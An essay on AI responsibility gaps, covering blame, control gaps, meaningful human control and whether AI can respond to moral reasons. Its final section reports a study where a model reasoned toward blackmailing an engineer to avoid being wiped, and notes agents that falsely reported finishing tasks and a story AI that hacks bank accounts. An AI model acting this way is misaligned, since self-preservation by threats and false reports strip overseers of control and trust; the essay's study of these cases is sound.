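Champagne's more interesting objection is that nobody can be careless about a truly autonomous machine, because nobody can foresee and limit what it does. He is also replying to Demirtas, who compared deploying an AI with shooting an arrow after taking every reasonable precaution. Champagne compares it instead with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose where they go. He asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we would not, and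 if a police chief did and a bullet swerved into a passer-by, everyone would blame the chief. Champagne also says that people can refrain from releasing such machines. His example therefore suggests that owners have more to answer for when they release a less predictable machine.

### Denying the gap, and welcoming it

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology has opened a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, places him among philosophers who think responsibility is richer and more dynamic than Matthias assumes.

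Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate over responsibility gaps has made little progress because it repeats an older one that goes back to Strawson. On one view, people should blame someone only if he is already responsible, which depends on facts such as his control and knowledge. On the other, people's practices of blaming and resenting one another make someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon found philosophers on both sides who deny that there is a gap, but everyone they found who believes in one takes the first view.

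The second view, which puts the practice first, makes the gap easier to deny. But toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them, so defenders of this view have to explain when blame is fitting, and control and foresight are obvious candidates. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments mostly blamed the AI when it chose to rob the bank, and defenders must decide whether to count that as evidence about the AI or as a mistake. A richer idea of responsibility does help Tigard in another way, because people can ask developers for explanations and repairs when blame would be unfair.

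Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because somebody will have a serious complaint whatever a person does. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients faces such a choice. If a machine chose between the patients, she would not have to carry the burden of choosing.

Letting a machine choose between patients is humane in a way, but it is less clear that this removes any blame. A doctor who chooses on defensible grounds was never blameworthy, so the machine spares her only anguish. Someone also has to decide how much age or the chance of recovery should count, which is the same tragic choice made once for many patients. A committee with time to think might make that choice better than a tired doctor at night, which would be a good reason to delegate, but the committee would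 then be responsible for the rule.

### Four gaps

All these arguments are about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) start from Hart's senses of responsibility, among other accounts, and say that AI threatens several things that people confuse by calling them all "responsibility".

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
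| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Engineers who think only of the technical benefits |

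The division is useful because one of these gaps can exist without the others. A doctor who relies on a program she can't explain may be unable to give her patient reasons for a diagnosis, even when it is correct and nobody has been harmed. If the diagnosis is wrong, she may be to blame because she relied on something she didn't understand.

The gap in active responsibility differs from the others because the responsibility itself often remains. Engineers who never think about the harm their product might do still have a duty to think about it, and if they could have done so, they can be blamed for neglecting it. Where this supposed gap appears, there therefore tends to be no gap in culpability, because someone did something wrong.

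Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Companies and government departments had already produced cases in which harm resulted from the work of many people and it was hard to blame any of them. Automated driving adds more such cases, since those who contributed to a single crash may include a driver, a car manufacturer, several software companies, other drivers whose journeys supplied data, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences.

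### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap comes down either to this problem or to one about collective agents such as companies. If an AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, he thinks we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective. If it can't, then whatever other kind of agency it has, the question is how to divide responsibility among the people who built and used it. He allows that AI differs from earlier technologies in that people now have to answer for huge databases and training criteria, and the systems are more numerous and widespread.

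Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish the problem of many hands from the responsibility gap. Their example of many hands is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out who was to blame for what. In a responsibility gap, investigation would not help because nobody is to blame.

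Königs's example of the lone engineer raises a similar doubt. If she takes every reasonable care this time and her vehicle still injures someone, the problem cannot be how to divide responsibility among many people, because only one person is involved. Llorca Albareda could reply that the injury is just an accident, and he would probably be right, but then some supposed responsibility gaps are accidents rather than cases of many hands.

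In some cases of many hands, though, it is hard to find even one person who did anything seriously wrong. Suppose ten companies each supply a part of an AI system, and each part causes one harmful error per 100,000 decisions, which everyone regards as acceptable. Together the parts cause about one error per 10,000 decisions, so a million decisions produce about 100 errors, ten from each part. Yet every part met the standard, and an investigator who knew everything about the suppliers might still find nothing to blame any of them for.

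One response, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* attributes to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is to hold everyone who contributed causally to such an outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. That closes the gap by giving up the requirement of control and foresight, and it is hard on a supplier who did exactly what it promised. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, likewise thinks that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. The case of the ten suppliers has a simpler answer. Somebody put the parts together and somebody put the system into service, and adding up the risks was surely part of their job. If they didn't do it, they are to blame. If they did and went ahead anyway, they have to defend that decision.

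That answer works only if someone has the job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an AI agent may act on instructions from its developer and its user together with material from other agents and its tools, so there may be no one who combined them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds agents whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies and agents that keep running after their owners die. A shell company only conceals a responsible person. A dead owner is a harder case because she can't explain the agent or switch it off, although she could have foreseen when she started it that it might outlive her.

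## Responsibility through earlier choices, and the duty to secure control

An owner whose AI agent keeps running after her death cannot control what it does. If people blame her, it must be for something she did earlier, such as starting the agent without giving anyone a way to stop it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame, and think philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps have paid too little attention to it.

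### The people behind the machine

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent decides and does, from *enablers*, who design, make or regulate it. They also count companies as artificial agents. A company has both operators and enablers, but a fully autonomous machine has only enablers.

In one of their examples, safety officers and managers at a factory fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The day-to-day staff have an excuse because checking those measures was not their job, so the blame goes to the safety officers and managers. In another version, a self-driving car causes the harm. The car is a *minimal agent*, which has goals and acts on them but cannot respond to moral reasons, so nobody is directly to blame. The engineers may still be indirectly to blame if they were careless.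 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that designers, makers or regulators bear this indirect blame.

Tracing usually links a person's later act to their own earlier choice. The woman who kept drinking at the party is the same woman who later hit the cyclist, so she can't use her drunkenness as an excuse. With a machine, one agent makes the earlier choice and another acts later. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this with sabotage, where someone who tampers with another person's car may be to blame for the crash, while the driver still has an excuse.

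The comparison shows that blame can reach across two agents, but not how much blame an engineer deserves for a slight fault. Unlike a saboteur, careless engineers don't want the crash. They may also know less than the drunk driver did, since she had years of experience of what she does after four drinks, while they have to predict what a new system will do for strangers. In one respect, though, the engineers' position is worse than a saboteur's. If the driver of a sabotaged car noticed the damage and set off anyway, her free choice might break the causal chain. On the usual view of machines, the car's choice can't do that for the engineers.

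Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, worry that people could use artificial agents to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up a machine for this purpose is indirectly to blame for what it does. They are surely right, though a victim may find it hard to prove this purpose.

Indirect blame still requires someone to have been at fault earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if every enabler took proper care, the harm was an accident and no blame is missing. A defender of responsibility gaps would reply that some blame is missing in such a case, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue is impossible.

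### The incoherence argument

By their definition, there is a responsibility gap if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They argue that nothing could meet this definition:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
3. Whenever blame is fitting, people have a reason to assign it.
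4. Whenever people have a reason to assign blame, it is possible to assign it.
5. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to assign it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The first two lines are the two halves of the definition, which they assume in order to refute it. The third follows from how they use "fitting", which they tie to having a reason. The fourth applies the philosopher Bart Streumer's general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible.

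As written, the conclusion doesn't follow. The second line covers only human beings, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think companies are probably moral agents. If so, it could be fitting to blame a company for something that none of its staff were to blame for, and then the first two lines would both be true. They can repair this by changing "any human being" to "anyone at all", the wording they use elsewhere.

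The fourth line is harder to repair. Its general principle is open to doubt, since the man in Vincent's example who spent all his money on trinkets still seems to have a reason to repay his debts. But even if the principle is true, it concerns what people are able to do, and people are able to blame almost anything. According to Herodotus, the Persian king Xerxes had his men whip the sea after a storm. In this sense people can blame the engineers, or the car, so the second line is false.

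People who believe in responsibility gaps mean that it is impossible to blame anyone *fairly*. If "possible" has that meaning in every line, they will accept the second line, but the fourth then means that whenever there is reason to blame, somebody deserves blame. The principle about impossible actions doesn't support that claim, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could make a simpler argument that doesn't need Streumer's principle. Blame needs a target, so if blame is fitting, it must be fitting to blame someone in particular. Whether that is an engineer or the machine, someone is to blame, so there is no gap. I can't see how anyone who accepts their definition could answer this argument.

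Defenders of gaps can instead define them differently. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow people to assign and how much "robust intuitions" suggest that someone should bear. Such mismatches are obviously possible, so the question becomes whether to trust the intuitions. Veluwenkamp has since taken a milder position in a solo paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). He calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

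### If a human had done it

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a definition that the incoherence argument does not touch. In his example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes some surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. (Sparrow's aircraft made no such mistake.) For Himmelreich, a responsibility gap exists if and only if:

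1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. no one is responsible for it; and
3. if a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

Nothing here says that blame is fitting, and the three conditions can clearly all be true together.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to the third condition, which they call an anthropomorphic mistake. They argue that if the drone is only a minimal agent, it is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does something terrible. Himmelreich acknowledges a similar problem with his definition, which also covers animals, so a bear that kills a camper would create a responsibility gap. He hesitates to say that such gaps are a problem in themselves.

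So the comparison with a human does not show that anyone ought to be blamed. It can still be useful when a machine, unlike the bear, takes over a human job. Air forces can put human pilots on trial, so a government considering replacing them with drones has good reason to ask whom it could put on trial afterwards. But the comparison has to be fair. If a careful pilot with the same images would have made the same mistake, she would have had an excuse, and Himmelreich's own example would fail his third condition.

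Himmelreich denies that the commander lacked control. On his account, she controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. She therefore controlled whether soldiers in the region ran the risk of a wrongful attack, provided she was free not to send the drone. She did not control this particular bombing, because in some similar situations the drone would have recognised the surrender.

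This is a sensible place to look for control, and it fits well with indirect blame, because the commander exercised that control before the drone took off. But anyone who is free to release something dangerous or keep it locked up has this kind of control over the risk, including a careful person who releases something only slightly dangerous. To blame the commander, people also have to show that the risk was too high.

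### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that this is the real problem with artificial agents, rather than missing blame. On their definition, an agent has a *control gap* when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They include "emulate" to cover machines, since a car that cannot recognise the moral reasons against hitting children can still brake for them as reliably as if it could.

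How much control an agent needs depends on risk. An agent has a control gap when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober, careful driver who kills someone because the sun was in her eyes does not. The standard for machines may be stricter than the standard for people, since we forgive some flaws as part of being human and need not forgive similar ones in a machine. A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver could still have a control gap.

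Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a *duty of moral control*, a duty to prevent or close control gaps. It requires making sure that an agent will be able to fulfil its other duties. A driver has this duty regarding herself, which is why she should leave her car at home when she goes to a party. For a machine, the duty falls on its enablers. For example, manufacturers are responsible for how a drone works, and regulators for how close it may fly to people's houses.

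Enablers can neglect this duty before anyone gets hurt. A car that often fails to notice pedestrians has a control gap while it is still parked at the factory, and the people who let it leave in that state are directly to blame for the gap. If it then hits somebody, they are indirectly to blame for the injury. (Talbert would say that the injury makes them no more blameworthy than they already were.)

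The philosopher Christian List proposes instead that autonomous machines be allowed into high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, can be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this may settle who answers for an accident but leaves the machine as poorly controlled as before. That is a little unfair, because a representative who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but naming a representative does not in itself improve control over the machine.

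Their account ties control gaps too closely to fault. They say that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, and that any blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. But the guest who drove home after someone secretly poured vodka into her orange juice was blameless, and she still had a control gap, because she was as dangerous as any other drunk driver. A machine can likewise have a control gap without its enablers being at fault, if it has a dangerous flaw that no test could have revealed.

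They could answer that the acceptable level of risk depends on what the enablers could find out. A robot with an undetectable flaw would then have no control gap until someone invented a test for the flaw, when it would acquire one without having changed. It seems better to use "control gap" to describe the machine and to ask separately whether anyone is to blame for the gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a gap. The table applies them to the lifting robot that wrenched Tom's shoulders.

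| Way | How it works | The lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The agent itself comes to respond to moral reasons | It understands why it must not hurt Tom |
| Meaningful human control | People who understand the system can correct it | A carer stands by and can stop the arm in time |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent harm or limit it | The motor cannot pull hard enough to injure anyone |
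| Social control | Rules or conditions of use reduce the risk | The home uses it only in quiet rooms |

Moral agency and human control give the agent more control, or a better imitation of it, while safety engineering and social control reduce the amount it needs. The same methods work for companies. A building firm can put radio tags in its safety helmets so that sensors at the entrance detect anyone who isn't wearing one, and a bank can use its software to limit how much its staff may risk. A weaker motor seems the best choice for the robot, because it would have protected Tom whether or not the robot understood him over the noise of the lawnmower, and without anyone having to settle whether a robot can be a moral agent.

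### Two meanings of "causal control"

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "causal control" in two ways. In their conditions for blame, an agent had causal control over something if it performed the action or caused the consequence, which is a fact about a past event. In their definition of a control gap, causal control is something an agent has now, to a greater or lesser degree, and it can "fall short" of what the agent ought to have.

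These two senses of causal control can't be the same. A car parked at the factory has not hit anyone, so it has no causal control over an injury in the first sense, but it must already have too little in the second sense, or there would be no gap. A drone that bombs the wrong people has caused their deaths, so it lacks nothing in the first sense, but it selects its targets badly.

The simplest solution is to keep "causal control" for having caused something and to use "actual control" for how reliably the agent does what moral reasons require, whether or not it understands them. The definition of a control gap then works as intended. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp earlier compared a machine's causal control with the "guidance control" it should emulate, which also makes sense only if causal control comes in degrees.

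The ambiguity also affects the list of conditions for blame. If control means only having caused something, the driver who had her first seizure had control over the collision. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can still excuse her because they treat excuses as a separate check, but most philosophers expect the control condition itself to rule out blame in such a case.

### Meaningful human control

Machines that remain partly under human supervision need a different account, because the people and the machine have to exercise control together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what sort of control would avoid unreasonable risks and keep human responsibility from "evaporating", and they set two conditions for it.

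- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour follows the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

In this second condition, "tracing" means finding a suitable person, whereas in the drunk driver case it means finding an earlier choice. The two often coincide, since the person may be suitable because of a choice she made.

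The tracking condition requires more than Himmelreich's kind of control. If a drone bombs prisoners when, and only when, its commander orders it to, the commander has complete control on his account. But the drone does not respond to the moral reasons against bombing prisoners, so it fails the tracking condition if those are among the relevant reasons.

It is not obvious which reasons a system must track. A burglar's drone might track the burglar's reasons perfectly. Veluwenkamp has argued that the system must track good reasons, not just whatever motivates its user. But good reasons may apply to everyone, in which case tracking them doesn't show who is responsible for the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) answers that the relevant reasons are those that belong to a person's role. A professor, for example, has a duty of confidentiality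 as a member of her university and a duty to her students as their supervisor.

They apply this to an AI agent that manages such a professor's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable on its own because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week most refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the professor would be appalled if she knew. She would gain almost nothing from the agent if she approved every message herself, but if she looked only at weekly totals, she might not notice the problem until a student had given up.

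Baum and colleagues recommend that, before the agent starts, she set out her purposes, limits and priorities, and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she should inspect what it did and revise her instructions. They describe this as a way of closing a control gap. If the agent then neglects a student, they would ask whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect and whether she checked often enough for the risks involved, not whether she foresaw that particular refusal.

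This is a good standard for a busy person who cannot foresee individual decisions, but it depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. They accept that if nobody can properly oversee a high-risk agent, people should wait to deploy it.

### The supervisor who always agrees

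Organisations often try to keep control by having a person approve each decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a way to measure how much such a person contributes. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

human contribution = H(Z | system) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether a bank grants a loan, and H(Z) is how uncertain the outcome is over many cases. H(Z | system) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the system measured, concluded and selected. A score of 1 means the system made no difference to the outcomes, and 0 means it determined them all.

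Suppose a system recommends granting half of all loan applications and refusing the rest, and a supervisor signs every decision. If she always agrees, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome, so her score is 0 however many decisions she signs. If she overrules one recommendation in a hundred, split equally between grants and refusals, her score is only about 0.08.

A low score does not prove that she had no control. Perhaps she studied every application and would have overruled any mistake, but found none, like the driving instructor who never had to touch the dual controls. Nor does a high score prove that she supervised well, since she would score 1 if she ignored the system and tossed a coin for each applicant. Douer and Meyer measure how far the outcomes depend on something other than the system, not how well someone supervises it. The bank could test whether a supervisor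 who always agrees is paying attention by slipping some obviously wrong recommendations into her pile.

For single events, Douer and Meyer use two other measures. In their example, an alarm system reports a problem, but the person in charge has seen strong signs that there isn't one. The system's report alone would make the probability of a problem 72 per cent, and her observation alone would make it 1 per cent. Together they make it 8 per cent. By their measure, she supplied 79 per cent of the information behind that estimate, although the system is generally better than she is at detecting problems. She ignores the alarm, but there is a problem.

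She contributed a great deal to this bad outcome, but she was not at fault. On the second measure, her decision was fully reasonable because ignoring the alarm had a much better expected result than acting on it. The rubber-stamping supervisor may be the opposite case, someone who is to blame for contributing almost nothing.

Members of the public may blame a supervisor even when the supervisor's ability to prevent harm was limited. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment about crashes in partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. When a company adds a human supervisor to its system, that person may therefore take the blame for failures without adding much control.

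### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that a person can be responsible for a harm even when nobody was at fault, because by "responsible" he means *answerable*. Other people can ask an answerable person to explain and justify what she did. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not careless.

Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener supports this with Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who should take his children to the beach today but can't ought to do the next best thing, perhaps taking them tomorrow or at least apologising.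 The lorry driver can no longer protect the child, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

AI systems make many people answerable in this way. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, and it would not have crashed without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and so may testers, regulators and the designers of the car's display. Kiener sees a dilemma here, because questioning everyone is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

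The dilemma doesn't seem so bad, because victims could reasonably start with whoever knew or contributed most, and Kiener allows that people with a higher degree of responsibility may have to answer first. A more serious objection is that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, and getting explanations from twenty blameless people still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people had a fair system of answering to one another, it is unclear why they would also need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. I think that is right about real accidents. But then no blame is missing, because nobody deserves any, and this would be just as true if there were only one person to ask.

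Another way out of the dilemma is to look for the people who gave up control. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand) starts from the apparent paradox that new technology lets people control more of the world but also creates risks they can hardly control. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility mainly to those who voluntarily used their control to create the uncontrolled situation and expected to benefit personally. This gives victims a reason to approach the car company before the owner of a lorry that happened to be in the way. The requirement of personal benefit is more doubtful. Someone who carelessly releases a dangerous system for free has as much to answer for as someone who sells it, though the profit may be a good reason to make the seller pay more.

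### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Like Kiener, Goetze (2022) accepts in *Mind the Gap* that there may be nobody to blame, but he asks for more than an explanation. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded their child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

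Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*, which occurs when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The child acted independently, but the parents helped to make the child what it is. Software developers are similarly entangled with their systems. Even if a system learns from data, the developers chose the data, decided what to reward and judged when training was complete. So if an autonomous weapon kills a child, its developers should apologise, offer compensation where they can, explain what happened and try to stop it from happening again. They might even have to give up military work. By the same reasoning, developers can take some credit when a system does good.

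This describes well what decent developers would feel, but Goetze makes the duty stronger the more important the connection is to a person's identity. Suppose two engineers wrote equal parts of the weapon's software. One defines herself by her work, and the other works for the salary and thinks of himself mainly as a guitarist. On this account, she has a stronger duty to the child's family than he does. The family could fairly object that his lack of interest in his job should not reduce what he owes them.

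Goetze also gives a better reason: developers are usually in the best position to anticipate harm and to correct a system that causes it. This reason applies equally to the enthusiast and the guitarist. It also makes the duty depend partly on control again, since an engineer who left the company years ago can no longer correct the system, however proud of it she is. She may still be the only person who can explain to the family why it acted as it did.

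## Whether an artificial agent can meet the condition itself

An artificial system that recognised moral reasons might still correct itself when its makers no longer can. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list this as one way to close a control gap. People might then also have grounds to blame the system. To be a candidate for blame, it would have to cause outcomes, guide its actions by reasons, including moral ones, and act from a mechanism that is its own.

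Causing outcomes is the easy part. The AI in Henry Brown's story hacked into bank accounts, and millions of dollars went missing.

### A definition for machines

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility in a way that people could apply to an AI system and that the system could also use when deciding what to do. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. The last condition uses the word that Beckers is defining, so he replaces it with a comparison of probabilities, as the agent estimates them before acting. The agent meets this epistemic condition if some other action would have:

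1. made the outcome less likely; or
2. left the outcome just as likely, but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

Under an influential earlier definition by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, all that matters is how likely the agent was to cause the outcome. One of Beckers's examples shows a problem with this definition. A bomb has two switches, A and B, and three circuits, any of which will set it off. One circuit needs A on and B off, one needs B on and A off, and one needs only A on. An assassin controls B and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his colleague will turn on A.

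| What he does | Chance of an explosion | Chance that he is a cause of it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns his switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leaves it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns his switch on, the bomb will certainly explode, but he is a cause only if his colleague has left hers off. If he leaves his off and she turns hers on, his inaction completes the first circuit, so technically he is one of the causes.

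Suppose he turns his switch on, she leaves hers off, and the bomb explodes. He is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition, because he chose the action less likely to make him a cause. He is responsible under Beckers's condition, because he raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. The wiring is contrived, but a machine that used Braham and van Hees's condition to avoid responsibility would have a reason to turn the switch on.

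The second clause covers cases like a firing squad. A marksman who is sure the others will kill the prisoner doesn't make the death any more likely by shooting, but he could have avoided being a cause of it. Without this clause, everyone in the squad could escape responsibility on the same grounds.

Beckers also changes the causal condition. Braham and van Hees use a form of the NESS test that covers only direct causes, and extending it to longer chains has an absurd result. If one assassin holds his fire and another's bullet kills the victim, the extended test implies that the first helped to cause the death, because he left the victim standing where the second bullet could hit him. Beckers therefore counts an act as a cause only if some alternative would not have led to the outcome by the same route or a shorter version of it. The first assassin's only alternative was to shoot, which would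 have killed the victim by a shorter version of the route, so holding fire is not a cause.

Brown's AI could easily meet both conditions. Suppose it estimated that the bank's customers would lose money with probability 0.9 if it hacked their accounts, and 0.1 if it sold Brown's furniture instead, since other criminals might rob them anyway. Suppose it then hacked the accounts and caused the losses. Because 0.9 is greater than 0.1, the AI is responsible. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.8, plus a weighted amount for how much the agent's action raised its probability of being a cause.

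The formal definition uses the AI's own estimates. If the AI had believed that the customers would lose nothing from the hacking, it would not be responsible, however careless that belief was. The definition therefore leaves out negligence, because it doesn't consider what an agent should have known.

### The program that runs correctly

Beckers assumes that the control condition is always met. He notes that philosophers argue about the condition a great deal, but suggests that a simple version can work for current AI systems, in which whatever results from the correct operation of a system's program is under the system's control.

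The assumption of correct operation excludes some cases. If a power surge corrupts a robot's memory and its arm swings into a nurse, the robot did not control the swing. The assumption works rather like the voluntary act requirement in criminal law, which separates what a person does from a spasm. It is less clear what "correct operation" means for a neural network, because nobody wrote down what the network should do in each situation, and the computer can do all the arithmetic correctly while the system does something terrible.

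Even where it is clear what Beckers means by control, an agent can have it without having the control that blame requires. A drone built to bomb any group of people carrying rifles would be running exactly as its makers intended if it bombed soldiers who were walking towards it to surrender. It would have control in Beckers's sense but not Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, because it would have bombed the soldiers whatever reason there was to spare them.

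Beckers could accept this. He wants a definition that requires very little agency, and he treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame. The drone might be responsible for the deaths in this minimal sense. Anyone who wants to blame an AI still has to ask whether it responds to reasons.

Many AI systems respond to some reasons. For example, an AI agent that books the cheapest train would choose a different one if the fares changed. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List calls something an intentional agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. The booking agent plausibly qualifies. But Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons be moral, and List agrees that being a moral agent takes more than being an intentional one.

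### Seeing the moral reasons

Most of the evidence about moral reasons concerns language models, which generate text and now direct many AI agents. Their fluent writing about ethics proves little by itself, because a model might copy the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons.

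*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that requires the capacity for evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That conclusion can't settle whether an AI could be responsible, because competence in this sense already includes responsibility. Concern for others is a more useful criterion. If blame is a response to someone's lack of regard for others, as Talbert thinks, an AI's calm description of a victim's interests may not be enough to show that it had any regard for the victim.

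*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested a less demanding ability. It gave moral problems to six language models, all now superseded, and to members of the public. Both the models and the people had to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In the first experiment, which used 12 problems from published research, 590 people judged pairs of answers. Four of the six models did better than the public at picking out the relevant features, and no model did worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

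Published problems make it easy to pick out the relevant facts, because they leave out irrelevant details and use morally loaded words such as "steal". The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided such language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. 586 people judged the answers. Three of the six models did worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them.

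The differences were modest. Under the researchers' statistical model, judges would prefer the human answer to that of the worst performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 59% of the time. The comparison was also a little unfair to the AI models, because the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that training in ethics doesn't help with such cases, or that the judges couldn't tell that it had helped.

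These results show that a test can hide the difficulty by stating the moral features outright, which real tasks seldom do. Brown's request to "generate money quickly", for example, didn't mention the bank's customers. The results are only weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

### Acting on them

An agent that sees a moral reason may still ignore it. Anthropic put its Claude models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by acting unethically. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that decided to threaten him. The model noted that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but reasoned that being wiped would stop it from serving its goal.

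This model was receptive to a moral reason but failed to react to it. That alone would not excuse a person, such as the driver who was reading messages, if the same mechanism would have reacted to that reason in some other situation.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. In tests of this sort, they measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

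| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training conversations showed an AI advising a person who faced a dilemma, yet they changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. This training also used far less text than the training on similar situations. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values more closely, the rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a great deal. A model that had only memorised a list of forbidden acts would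 be unlikely to improve in this way.

Other results in the same work are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A name is not a reason to frame someone or commit blackmail, so someone who became more willing to do either under a different name would hardly show the sensible pattern of reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require.

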